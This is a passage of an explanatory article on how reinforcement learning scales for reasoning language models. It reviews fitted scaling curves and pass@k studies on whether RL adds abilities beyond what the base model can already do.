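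Models have since almost completely solved the original test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026, scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a later version made up of interactive environments, and the best model at the time scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On the same day, it scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

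The early weakness was therefore not a lasting limit on what reasoning models can do. But nobody outside the companies knows whether they overcame it with more RL, new ideas, or training on similar puzzles. The 37-point gap between the two Astra scores also shows how much the software around a model can affect its score.

There is strong evidence that reasoning training and longer thinking caused a large jump in mathematics and coding in 2024 and early 2025. Reasoning models outscore other models with the same base by about a year's worth of earlier progress, and GPT-5 beat a model that had probably used more training compute. It is much less clear how much of the rise since then came from further scaling of RL. Ord proposes testing this directly by giving a reasoning model ten times as much RL and measuring how its scores change at each length of thinking. AI companies could easily do this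 with their own models, but outsiders can only compare public releases, which combine RL with every other improvement.

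## How performance grows with RL compute

Several research groups have run experiments like the one Ord proposes, though on smaller models, to find a formula that predicts the results of a large RL run from small ones. Developers have had such formulas for pretraining since 2020. For RL, researchers still disagree about the shape of the curve, which determines how much the next tenfold increase in compute would improve performance.

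### Why pretraining is easier to predict

During pretraining, developers track the loss, which measures the errors in the model's next-token predictions. It follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in model size or text removes a fixed fraction of the error that more of it can remove. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, use the well-known "Chinchilla" version from 2022:

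L = E + a / N^α + b / D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of text. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited text, and the other letters are constants. For language, β is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in text shrinks the last term to 10^−0.28, or about 52%, of its previous size.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind explain in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* that RL lacks two properties that help scaling laws work in pretraining. A pretraining corpus stays the same as the model improves, but in RL the model generates its own training data, which changes as it learns. Pretraining loss also falls smoothly, whereas an RL reward measures whatever its designers chose, so it can stay flat while the model is learning something useful and then jump.

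### A curve with a ceiling

In October 2025, Khatri and colleagues proposed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, for RL:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the average pass rate on problems held out of training, C is the RL compute, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point.

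Their largest run had a ceiling of 64.5%, a midpoint of 10,909 chip-hours and a steepness of 1.70. If the model had started at 25%, an assumed figure, the curve would look like this:

| RL compute (chip-hours) | Share of the total gain | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10% | 29.0% |
| 10,000 | 46% | 43.3% |
| 30,000 | 85% | 58.5% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 63.6% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 64.5% |

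Going from 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours adds about 20 percentage points, and the next tenfold increase adds less than one. The exact numbers would differ with a different starting rate, but the gains would still shrink.

The ceiling applies to one model trained with one recipe on one set of problems. Changing any of these can move it, so RL may still be able to solve the remaining problems.

### Testing the forecast

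The study used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200s. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. The team set aside 1,000 problems and tested the model on them every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each.

The researchers first tested design choices one at a time, in runs of about 4,000 chip-hours, and combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 chip-hours. For each run, they fitted the curve to the first half and checked it against the second. Finally, they trained one model for 100,000 chip-hours and used the first 50,000 to predict the rest.

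The predictions were close, but the test was easier than it sounds. According to the fitted curve, the largest run had made 93% of its total gain by the halfway point. With a starting rate of 25%, only about two points remained for the second half, so a forecast of no change would also have been nearly right.

A power law predicted the ceiling less reliably than the sigmoid. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same first half, the predicted ceiling was 100%. When they left out the data before 5,000 chip-hours, it dropped to 74%, while the sigmoid gave 64.5% both times. The power law gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to the nearly flat part of the curve, between 30,000 and 60,000 chip-hours. A developer who chose the wrong formula could therefore expect a run to reach a perfect score when its performance was about to level off.

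Repeating a smaller ScaleRL run three times changed the estimated ceiling by at most 1.5 points, so the team treats differences of less than 2 points as noise. The sigmoid formula also assumes that training stays stable, so it could not have predicted that a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's GRPO would become unstable after about 6,000 chip-hours.

### What raises the ceiling

Recipes differed in their performance ceilings as well as in how fast they improved. ScaleRL reached a higher ceiling than the team's versions of the recipes from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and MiniMax. Even computing the last layer at higher precision, which reduces numerical mismatch, raised one setup's ceiling by nine points.

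But these effects don't simply add up. With the rest of ScaleRL in place, removing the extra precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although the extra precision still helped a larger model. Most runs with one choice reversed ended within 2 points of the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they approached it.

Larger changes to the setup had clearer effects:

| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint (chip-hours) | Steepness |
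|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Batches of 2,048 rollouts instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Longer responses, up to about 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance using a sixth of the RL compute. Larger batches and longer responses slowed training at first but raised the performance ceiling. If both batch sizes start from 25%, the fitted curves put the smaller batch about 18 points ahead at 8,000 chip-hours but behind from roughly 40,000. A developer who relied on short trials would therefore have chosen the smaller batch, even though the larger one does better in long runs.

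Within a single training run, each multiplication of compute does not keep producing a similar gain. This complicates the case for short timelines, whose first premise is that it does. For progress to stay steady from one generation of models to the next, developers would have to keep raising the performance ceiling, with larger models, longer responses, better training recipes or new problems to train on. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, but o3 probably did not just continue o1's curve.

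### Where the straight lines come from

OpenAI's o1 charts and Amodei's account of Anthropic's results describe a simpler pattern, in which the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Two later reports describe similar patterns, but they don't measure the same thing.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured the error rate, L = 1 − pass@1, on 500 similar problems and found that

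log L = −k · log C + constant

This relationship is linear in the logarithm of the error rate, not in the score. If k were 0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply the error rate by 0.79, so a 60% error rate would fall to 48%, then 38%, then 30%. The gains would shrink from 12 points to 10 to 8, slowly enough to look constant on a noisy chart.

Tan and colleagues could use the models with up to 32 billion parameters to predict how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. Larger models gained more from the same compute, but this advantage levelled off above 32 billion parameters. With little compute, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the largest one because it could train for more steps with the same amount.

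They also found that a 7-billion-parameter model could train on the same problems up to 25 times with no significant loss of performance, but overfitted at 100 times. Developers may therefore need fewer new problems than the number of rollouts suggests, at least in short runs like these.

The formula is the power law that Khatri and colleagues rejected, with its ceiling fixed at a score of 100%. It may describe these runs well because they ended before a lower ceiling became visible.

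The other report is Meta's account of Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026. Meta says pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems both grew with the logarithm of RL compute. According to Fortune (2026), the company described "smooth, predictable gains", but outsiders cannot check this claim.

Meta's charts measure compute in training steps, but steps can take different amounts of compute. If the model's responses get longer during training, later steps take more compute, and the return on compute is lower than it appears in the charts. Improvement on the training problems is also weaker evidence than improvement on new problems.

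### A straight line can be the middle of an S

Ord's warning about charts with a logarithmic axis, that the straight part may be the middle of an S, applies here too. Shen and colleagues show why by working out the sigmoid's slope, the gain per tenfold increase in compute:

slope = B · ln(10) · (R − R₀) · (A − R) / (A − R₀)

The curve is steepest when R is halfway between its starting value and its ceiling, and almost flat near either one. The slope changes slowly around the midpoint, so a short stretch of the curve there is almost straight. In the worked example above, the slope is 39 points per tenfold increase in compute at the midpoint and about 3 at 100,000 chip-hours. Someone who saw only the middle of the run couldn't tell how soon the gains would end.

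However, the sigmoids that Khatri and colleagues measured are roughly straight only over a short range of compute. With a steepness of 1.70, the middle half of the gain takes a 3.6-fold increase in compute. OpenAI's RL chart for o1 covers about a hundredfold increase. The middle half of the gain would span that range only if the steepness were below 0.5, and the lowest value in the ScaleRL study was 1.09.

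So if o1's line is part of a sigmoid, it is a much more gradual one. This could happen if the training problems varied widely in difficulty, so that the model was just starting to learn some when it had nearly finished learning others. It could also happen if the points came from several runs with different recipes. OpenAI has not published enough to tell.

### Pretraining and RL together in chess

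The ScaleRL study started each series of experiments from a fixed model, so it could not show how pretraining affects the returns to RL. In July 2026, Shen and colleagues studied this question with small models that play chess. Chess let them control all of the pretraining data, check every move exactly and carry out many complete training runs.

The models had 5 million to 1 billion parameters and were pretrained on human games from the website Lichess. Each move was written as four tokens from a vocabulary of only 81, so the models could not read or write English. Next, supervised fine-tuning taught them to reason by listing several possible continuations of a game before choosing a move. They were then trained on chess puzzles using RL with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for finding every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

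The team ran RL on models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, each at several stages of pretraining. This gave 36 combinations. Few of the runs lasted long enough to show a ceiling, so the researchers fitted straight lines:

R = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute. The function f gives the score at that amount, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. This gain depends on the model's size N and the number of pretraining tokens T.

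**Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL.** The rank correlation was 0.93 at the lowest reference amount of RL compute and 0.99 at the highest (1 would be a perfect match). Pretraining loss was a less accurate guide to performance before RL. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL, with a correlation of 0.84 between the slope of their improvement and the logarithm of the number of tokens.

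The researchers then asked how to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. Pretraining was the better use of extra compute while the model was weak, but its returns diminished once the model was reasonably good, and RL became the better use. From their formula, the researchers estimated a best RL share of about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter one, each at the budget where that size first becomes the best choice.

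These shares count arithmetic operations, not money or chip time. As R1-Zero showed, RL can use chips much less efficiently than pretraining, so a 32% share of the operations could take well over 32% of the budget. The percentages are unlikely to apply directly to language models, because pretraining loss falls much faster with extra data in chess, where β is 0.68, than in language models, where it is 0.28.

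**In the larger models, pass@1 kept improving with RL, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly.** Extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more than extra RL did. Only the smallest of the four models improved sharply on pass@16, mostly early in training. Meta reports rising pass@16 for Muse Spark, but it measured this on training problems, whereas the chess results come from separate test puzzles.

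To find out why, the researchers compared each model's probabilities for possible moves before and after RL. If RL only strengthened existing preferences, raising all the old probabilities to the same power and rescaling them should give the new ones. This rule fitted only moderately well, and the best-fitting power varied widely between positions.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it also raised some correct moves from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it more often reinforced a wrong move that the model already preferred. The researchers think this mixture explains the flat pass@16.

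The unlikely moves are good evidence that RL can do more than strengthen a model's first choice, but a move with a probability below 5% isn't necessarily new to the model. One with a 4% probability would appear at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. RL taught the models to consider more alternatives, but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves.

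To test whether the pattern held outside chess, the team pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and ran RL from 14 checkpoints, taken between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining. Again, lower pretraining loss predicted better results after RL, and checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster. The pattern is therefore less likely to be specific to chess, although this evidence comes from a single small model.

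The gains from each unit of RL compute depend on how much pretraining came first, so RL is not a fully separate way to turn compute into capability. A company that moved its whole budget from pretraining to RL would eventually see those gains shrink.

### The case against a universal law

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues tested how widely RL scaling laws apply. They trained small game-playing agents, not language models, on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game with several levels. Using runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP, they predicted the results of runs with 10 and 100 times as much compute.

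Average reward was a poor basis for prediction, and in Craftax it did not even fit the smaller runs well. The researchers had more success with a version of Elo, the rating system used in chess. They compared two agents on the same set of game levels and counted a win for whichever scored higher on each. In Craftax, the best rating followed

Elo = 224 · log₁₀ C − 1,987

At that rate, an agent trained with ten times as much compute should beat its predecessor on about 78% of levels.

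At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the predictions were within about 50 points in both games. At 10¹⁹, both agents fell about 80 points short, roughly a third of the gain expected from a tenfold increase. This could be the start of a plateau, but the team tried only one model size per game at that scale, so a poorly chosen size might also explain it. The Craftax agent still set a record, scoring 54.0% of the maximum compared with 20.6% for the best earlier result, though it trained on far more data.

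The choice of measure therefore affects whether a curve looks predictable. A rating has a drawback too. It only compares agents with each other, so a gain of 224 points doesn't show how much more of the game an agent can complete.

One part of the Craftax results went against the overall trend. The larger of two models performed better at 10¹⁴ FLOP, the smaller one at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger one again at 10¹⁵. The researchers suspect the game's design was the cause. Agents first learned to fight enemies, which is easy and earns rewards. They then discovered how to enter the dungeon, which earns more, and stopped fighting because the first level doesn't require it. Since the new skill replaced the old one, the agents didn't need a larger network, and the smaller model could play more of the game with the same compute.

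Zheng and colleagues conclude that no scaling law will hold for every RL environment, because how learning proceeds depends on how rewards interact with the rest of the task. The study used one algorithm and two games, so it can't show how common such reversals are. But it does show that the rule for choosing a model size can fail over some range even when the overall trend looks smooth. Language models trained on a mixture of tasks could have the same problem if one skill crowds out another.

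### How far the curves can be extended

There is good evidence that performance can be forecast a little further along the same run. In both large studies of language models, earlier results predicted later ones as long as the model, recipe and problems stayed the same and training remained stable. Developers can save a great deal of money by using such forecasts to abandon unpromising recipes early.

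Extending a curve to other tasks is much harder to justify. After RL on mathematics, Tan and colleagues' models improved on other mathematics tests but only marginally on coding and science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Training on several subjects helps, but the subjects still follow different curves. When Khatri and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and code together, the curve for mathematics had a steepness of 2.05 and the curve for code had a steepness of 1.09.

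Even within mathematics, runs with small batches stopped improving on separate benchmarks while their scores on problems held out from the training set kept rising. A developer watching only the fitted curve would have missed this. For work that a program can't check, there may be no reliable pass rate to plot.

Extrapolating to the largest models is uncertain for other reasons. The 100,000-chip-hour run used an 8-billion-parameter model, and the chess study measured the effects of at most about 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, roughly a sixtieth of the estimate for R1-Zero. Larger models reached higher ceilings, which supports optimistic forecasts, but efficiency flattened above 32 billion parameters, which weakens them. Companies also train their best models to use tools and carry out long tasks, which Khatri and colleagues leave to future work.

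Neither a ceiling measured on a small model nor a straight line on a company's chart can therefore show whether RL at the frontier will keep improving performance. The line could be the middle of a sigmoid, which looks nearly straight. For forecasting AI progress, it would be more useful to know how much each new generation of models and training problems raises the ceiling, and how much compute that takes, but none of these studies measured this for a frontier model.

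## Whether RL can exceed what the base model can already do

A training run's ceiling is the point where RL stops improving a model, but it doesn't explain why the gains stop. RL may only make the base model's existing solutions more likely, in which case the gains would end once the trained model reliably finds what the base model finds occasionally. Alternatively, RL may also produce solutions the base model would never have found.

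The answer affects how far RL can go without better pretraining. If RL only strengthens solutions the base model already contains, the supply is fixed, and a company that exhausts it needs a better base model. If RL produces new solutions, a model could use what it learned on one set of problems to solve harder ones, and then harder ones still. The second hypothesis would better support short AI timelines, although the first can also leave a lot of room for improvement.

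### Two problems and 256 attempts

Researchers usually test this by giving both models many attempts at each problem. If RL only strengthens existing solutions, the base model should catch up when it has enough attempts. To estimate pass@k, they sample n attempts per problem, where n is at least k, count the number of correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

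C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random are all wrong. With two correct attempts out of 16, pass@8 is 77%. When k equals n, a problem scores 1 if at least one attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, so the last point on a pass@k curve can depend on a few lucky attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first on 30% of attempts and the second on 2%. After RL, the model solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

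| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model does better when both models get six or fewer attempts, and the base model does better with seven or more. The trained model is the better choice for someone who needs one answer, but the base model is better for someone with a reliable verifier and enough money for 256 attempts.

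The 0% matters a great deal, but nobody can measure it exactly. If the trained model solved the second problem once in 1,000 attempts, its average pass@256 across the two problems would be 61%.

### Base models catch up

The best-known evidence for the first hypothesis comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, released in April 2025 by Yue, Chen and colleagues. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, with RL-trained versions on six mathematics benchmarks. They also ran similar comparisons on programming and on questions about images, using starting models that had already had some fine-tuning.

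The RL-trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

The trained models also solved few problems that the base models missed. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. A model distilled from R1 scored higher than its base model at every point on the curve. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning, but that RL as practised at the time could not.

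They supported this by measuring perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. The base model found the RL-trained model's responses about as predictable as its own most typical responses. This evidence is limited because it comes from only two AIME problems, and because perplexity averages over all the tokens in a response, so it can hide a decisive step that the base model would rarely take. If the base model gave a single token in a 1,000-token response a 0.1% chance instead of near-certainty, the perplexity would rise by only about 0.7%.

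The base models also didn't always have the advantage. When Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with six RL algorithms, all six versions scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH problems at 256 attempts, by up to 1.2 points. On a separate set of olympiad-level problems, pass@256 fell as training continued, from 69.1% before RL to 68.3% after 150 steps and 63.9% after 450, while pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%.

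On those olympiad-level problems, each algorithm's pass@1 after 150 steps was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. So even if RL can only make solutions the base model already produces more likely, these runs had achieved less than a third of the possible gain.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) went further and counted the questions each model gained and lost. They allowed up to 16,384 attempts per question on some puzzles and at least 1,024 on most other tests. The tests covered mathematics, science, code, factual questions and logic puzzles.

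| RL-trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of these gains and losses must be due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts on average, and two identical copies get 1,000 attempts each, there is a nearly 50% chance that only one copy will solve it. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain a ratio of 175 to 48.

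The losses were still small compared with what the models kept, and the gains in reliability were sometimes huge. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, a ProRL model got 96% right on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% on the first attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the starting model scored 40%.

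Wu and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Rulin Shao and colleagues, which reported that RL improved some Qwen models at mathematics even when the rewards were random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the training must have strengthened something the models already did. One possible explanation is GRPO's clipping rule, which allows larger increases in probability for likely tokens than for unlikely ones. Random updates could then reinforce a model's existing tendencies, which would help if those tendencies suited the test.

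A higher score after RL is therefore not enough to show that a model learned from the rewards. This caution applies to much of the research on both sides of the dispute, because it uses Qwen models. Correct rewards may still be useful, and other model families may respond differently.

### Lucky guesses

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and this is more likely to happen at least once when it gets many attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

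Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure than pass@k, called CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It uses the same formula but counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO, and had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model check each chain several times.

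The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but on the stricter measure the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 exam is the better test because it took place after the base model's training data ended. The gap was much less clear on two easier mathematics benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also explain why RL that rewards only answers can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, it receives a higher average reward. Suppose 20% of a model's chains are sound, and sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time, while unsound chains do so 10% of the time. In a large group, GRPO gives sound chains an average advantage of about +1.46 and unsound ones about −0.36. Training still rewards lucky guesses, but it makes sound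 reasoning more common overall.

This argument explains how sound reasoning becomes more common, which is compatible with either hypothesis. It could be correct even if the trained model never produces a chain of reasoning that the base model couldn't.

Guessing also can't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues took the hardest grade-school problems the base model had solved, read the chains of thought that reached the right answer, and found at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 problems. On AIME they found one for five of six, excluding one ambiguous case. The base models also caught up in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

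The judging model is another source of doubt, since over 1,024 attempts it has many chances to accept a bad chain of thought or reject a good one. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and tried stricter and looser voting rules. Their result is good evidence that ordinary pass@k overstates what base models can do on AIME, at least for this pair of models. It doesn't rule out the base model catching up with more attempts.

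### Reaching problems the starting model never solves

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia developed ProRL to test whether earlier RL runs had been too short and narrow. They trained a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and periodically replaced the reference copy that limits how far the model can drift from it. They reported that the trained model could solve problems the base model could not.

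*The Invisible Leash?*, whose authors include Liu and three other members of the ProRL team, reports more mixed results for the same models. Of the 48 questions that the second version gained, 39 were outside mathematics. An earlier version kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested on three kinds of puzzle, including BoxNet, in which the model has to plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets. ProRL widened coverage on some tasks, but overall it lost more questions than it gained.

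Longer training does not by itself take a model beyond what its base model can do. Wu and colleagues followed a DAPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and its coverage of the 2025 AIME and Minerva rose at some checkpoints but ended below where it began. On a set of olympiad problems, the model could solve 13 new problems after 30 steps but had lost 22, compared with the base model. By step 300 it had gained only 5 and lost 61.

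Yuan and colleagues argue that RL can create new skills by combining old ones. A model may perform two operations separately but rarely chain them together. If RL rewards the occasional success, the model can learn the combination as a skill in its own right. Critics can object that the base model already had all the parts, but most of what a mathematics student learns after the first few years also combines things the student already knew.

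GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. Yet Yiyou Sun and colleagues reported cases in programming where a model that had never solved a kind of problem suddenly began to solve it. Partial credit is one way to get past the stage where every attempt fails. If a program that passes three of ten tests earns more than one that passes none, the model can improve before it has written a fully correct program.

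A teacher can also supply the first correct solution to a problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) let a model attempt each training problem 256 times and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. They chose ten problems that the model solved only after many attempts and ten that it just failed to solve. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems, then ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They did this for three rounds, measuring the model's success on the problems again at the start of each.

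The new method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models across five models and three mathematics tests, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a starting model failed all 256 attempts, the new method solved 226. The totals imply that it also failed to solve 38 problems the starting models had solved.

The teacher adds outside information, so this result doesn't show what RL can do alone. But it suggests that RL may need only a little outside help compared with the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used for distillation.

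Some of the starting scores look suspiciously low, though. One of the five models, with 8 billion parameters and distilled from a later version of R1, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt and 17% within 256 attempts, yet Wen and colleagues considered it good enough to judge AIME solutions. The test settings may have cut off its reasoning before it could answer. If so, some of the gains could come from learning to finish in time.

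### A test with gains and losses

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley tried to explain in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* why studies kept disagreeing. They used GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained another copy of the Qwen model on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They then gave each model 1,024 attempts at every test question.

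| Test and model | pass@1 before and after RL on mathematics | pass@1024 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Qwen | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025, Gemma | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| Programming contests, Qwen | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| BoxNet, Qwen | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |
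| BoxNet, Gemma | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

Coverage fell in seven of nine comparisons on mathematics, counting the Qwen model that also trained on code. It rose in every comparison on BoxNet, where adding programming problems to the training brought Qwen's coverage to 67%. Adding those problems also lowered Qwen's coverage on programming contests to 60.5%, even though its pass@1 there rose to 31.6%.

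The AIME changes look much less impressive question by question. On the 2024 exam, the Qwen model failed to solve two questions that the base model had solved, one three times and the other once in 1,024 attempts. On the 2025 exam, it solved two that the base model had not, one of them only once. Cheng and colleagues calculate that neither change is statistically significant. A model that fails all 1,024 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 0.29%.

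Other questions changed far too much to be due to chance. The Gemma model failed one BoxNet question on all 1,024 attempts before RL and solved it on 749 afterwards. The Qwen base model solved one programming problem on 375 attempts, but the version trained on mathematics and code never solved it, because all its programs were too slow. RL can therefore make a model fairly reliable on a problem it could practically never solve before, but it can also make a model lose a useful ability.

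### New routes or old ones

Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions from Qwen before RL on mathematics, and another 16 after. They used one language model to group the responses by their main approach and another to check the groups. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses used an approach that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 responses to the same question.

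One programming problem was to find where one pattern of letters appears close to another. All 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's used binary search, a much faster method. Sixteen responses are too few to establish that this method was new, because a route that the base model takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. A second batch of 16 base responses would also contain some routes missing from the first, so the 12.7% is best read as an upper limit on new routes in this sample.

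Cheng and colleagues explain both the gains and the losses with a simple mathematical model. A language model first picks a strategy from a fixed list, then carries it out. RL favours the strategies that worked on the training problems, and this preference carries over to a new problem to the extent that the model represents the two problems similarly. After long training, the model keeps only the most strongly favoured strategies, in the same proportions as before:

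P(valid strategy after RL) = P₀(strategies both favoured and valid) / P₀(favoured strategies)

Suppose a base model picks strategy A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%, and that training favours B and C, changing these probabilities to 0%, 90% and 10%. If the model always carries out its chosen strategy correctly, its chance of solving a new problem that requires C at least once in 64 attempts rises from 47% to 99.9%. On a problem that requires A, its success rate per attempt falls from 90% to zero.

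RL can thus widen or narrow coverage without adding a strategy to the model's list. The effect on pass@k depends mainly on problems that the model solves about once in k attempts, which is why BoxNet, where the starting models rarely succeeded, left so much room for improvement. Because the theory assumes a fixed list, it can't be used to determine whether RL ever adds a new strategy, but it does show that wider coverage isn't proof of one.

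### Transfer and extrapolation

The same theory predicts that training on mathematics will help with some other tasks and harm others, which is what Cheng and colleagues found. These are the single-attempt scores after RL on mathematics alone:

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
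| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

The two models trained on the same problems, but on three of these five tests, one model's score rose while the other's fell. So a developer can't predict transfer from the training data alone.

Some losses do not reflect weaker reasoning. In one ToolUse example, the Qwen model made the correct call, then invented further interaction and repeated the call, so the verifier marked the response wrong. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's mathematics solutions caused wider losses, lowering Gemma's scores on all 14 tests outside mathematics, including the three in programming.

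Cheng and colleagues also tested how well early results predict later ones. They fitted both a sigmoid and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one also trained on code levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning.

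The extrapolation only doubles the compute, and the fitted ceilings are too unstable to support a longer one. The estimated ceiling for one model's programming scores was 48.5% when the researchers measured compute in chip-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. They warn against reading these values as long-run limits.

### Does one success in a million attempts count?

Most of the large, repeatable gains in these studies are in reliability on problems that the starting model could already solve within a few hundred or a few thousand attempts. This is fairly settled for models of up to 32 billion parameters. Whether coverage also grows depends on the task and the number of attempts. Coverage tends to shrink slightly on mathematics that the base model already covers well, and to grow on tasks where early successes are rare but possible. Ring-Zero's early rise in pass@1024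 and the flat pass@16 of the larger chess models fit this pattern.

The rest of the disagreement is partly about what "can already do" means. A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so in principle it can produce any text that fits within its length limit, including proofs that nobody has found. By that standard, RL could never add anything, whatever experiments showed. Yue and colleagues recognise this problem and rely on what base models do within about 1,024 attempts. Wu and colleagues likewise count a question as accessible only if the chance of solving it exceeds a stated threshold.

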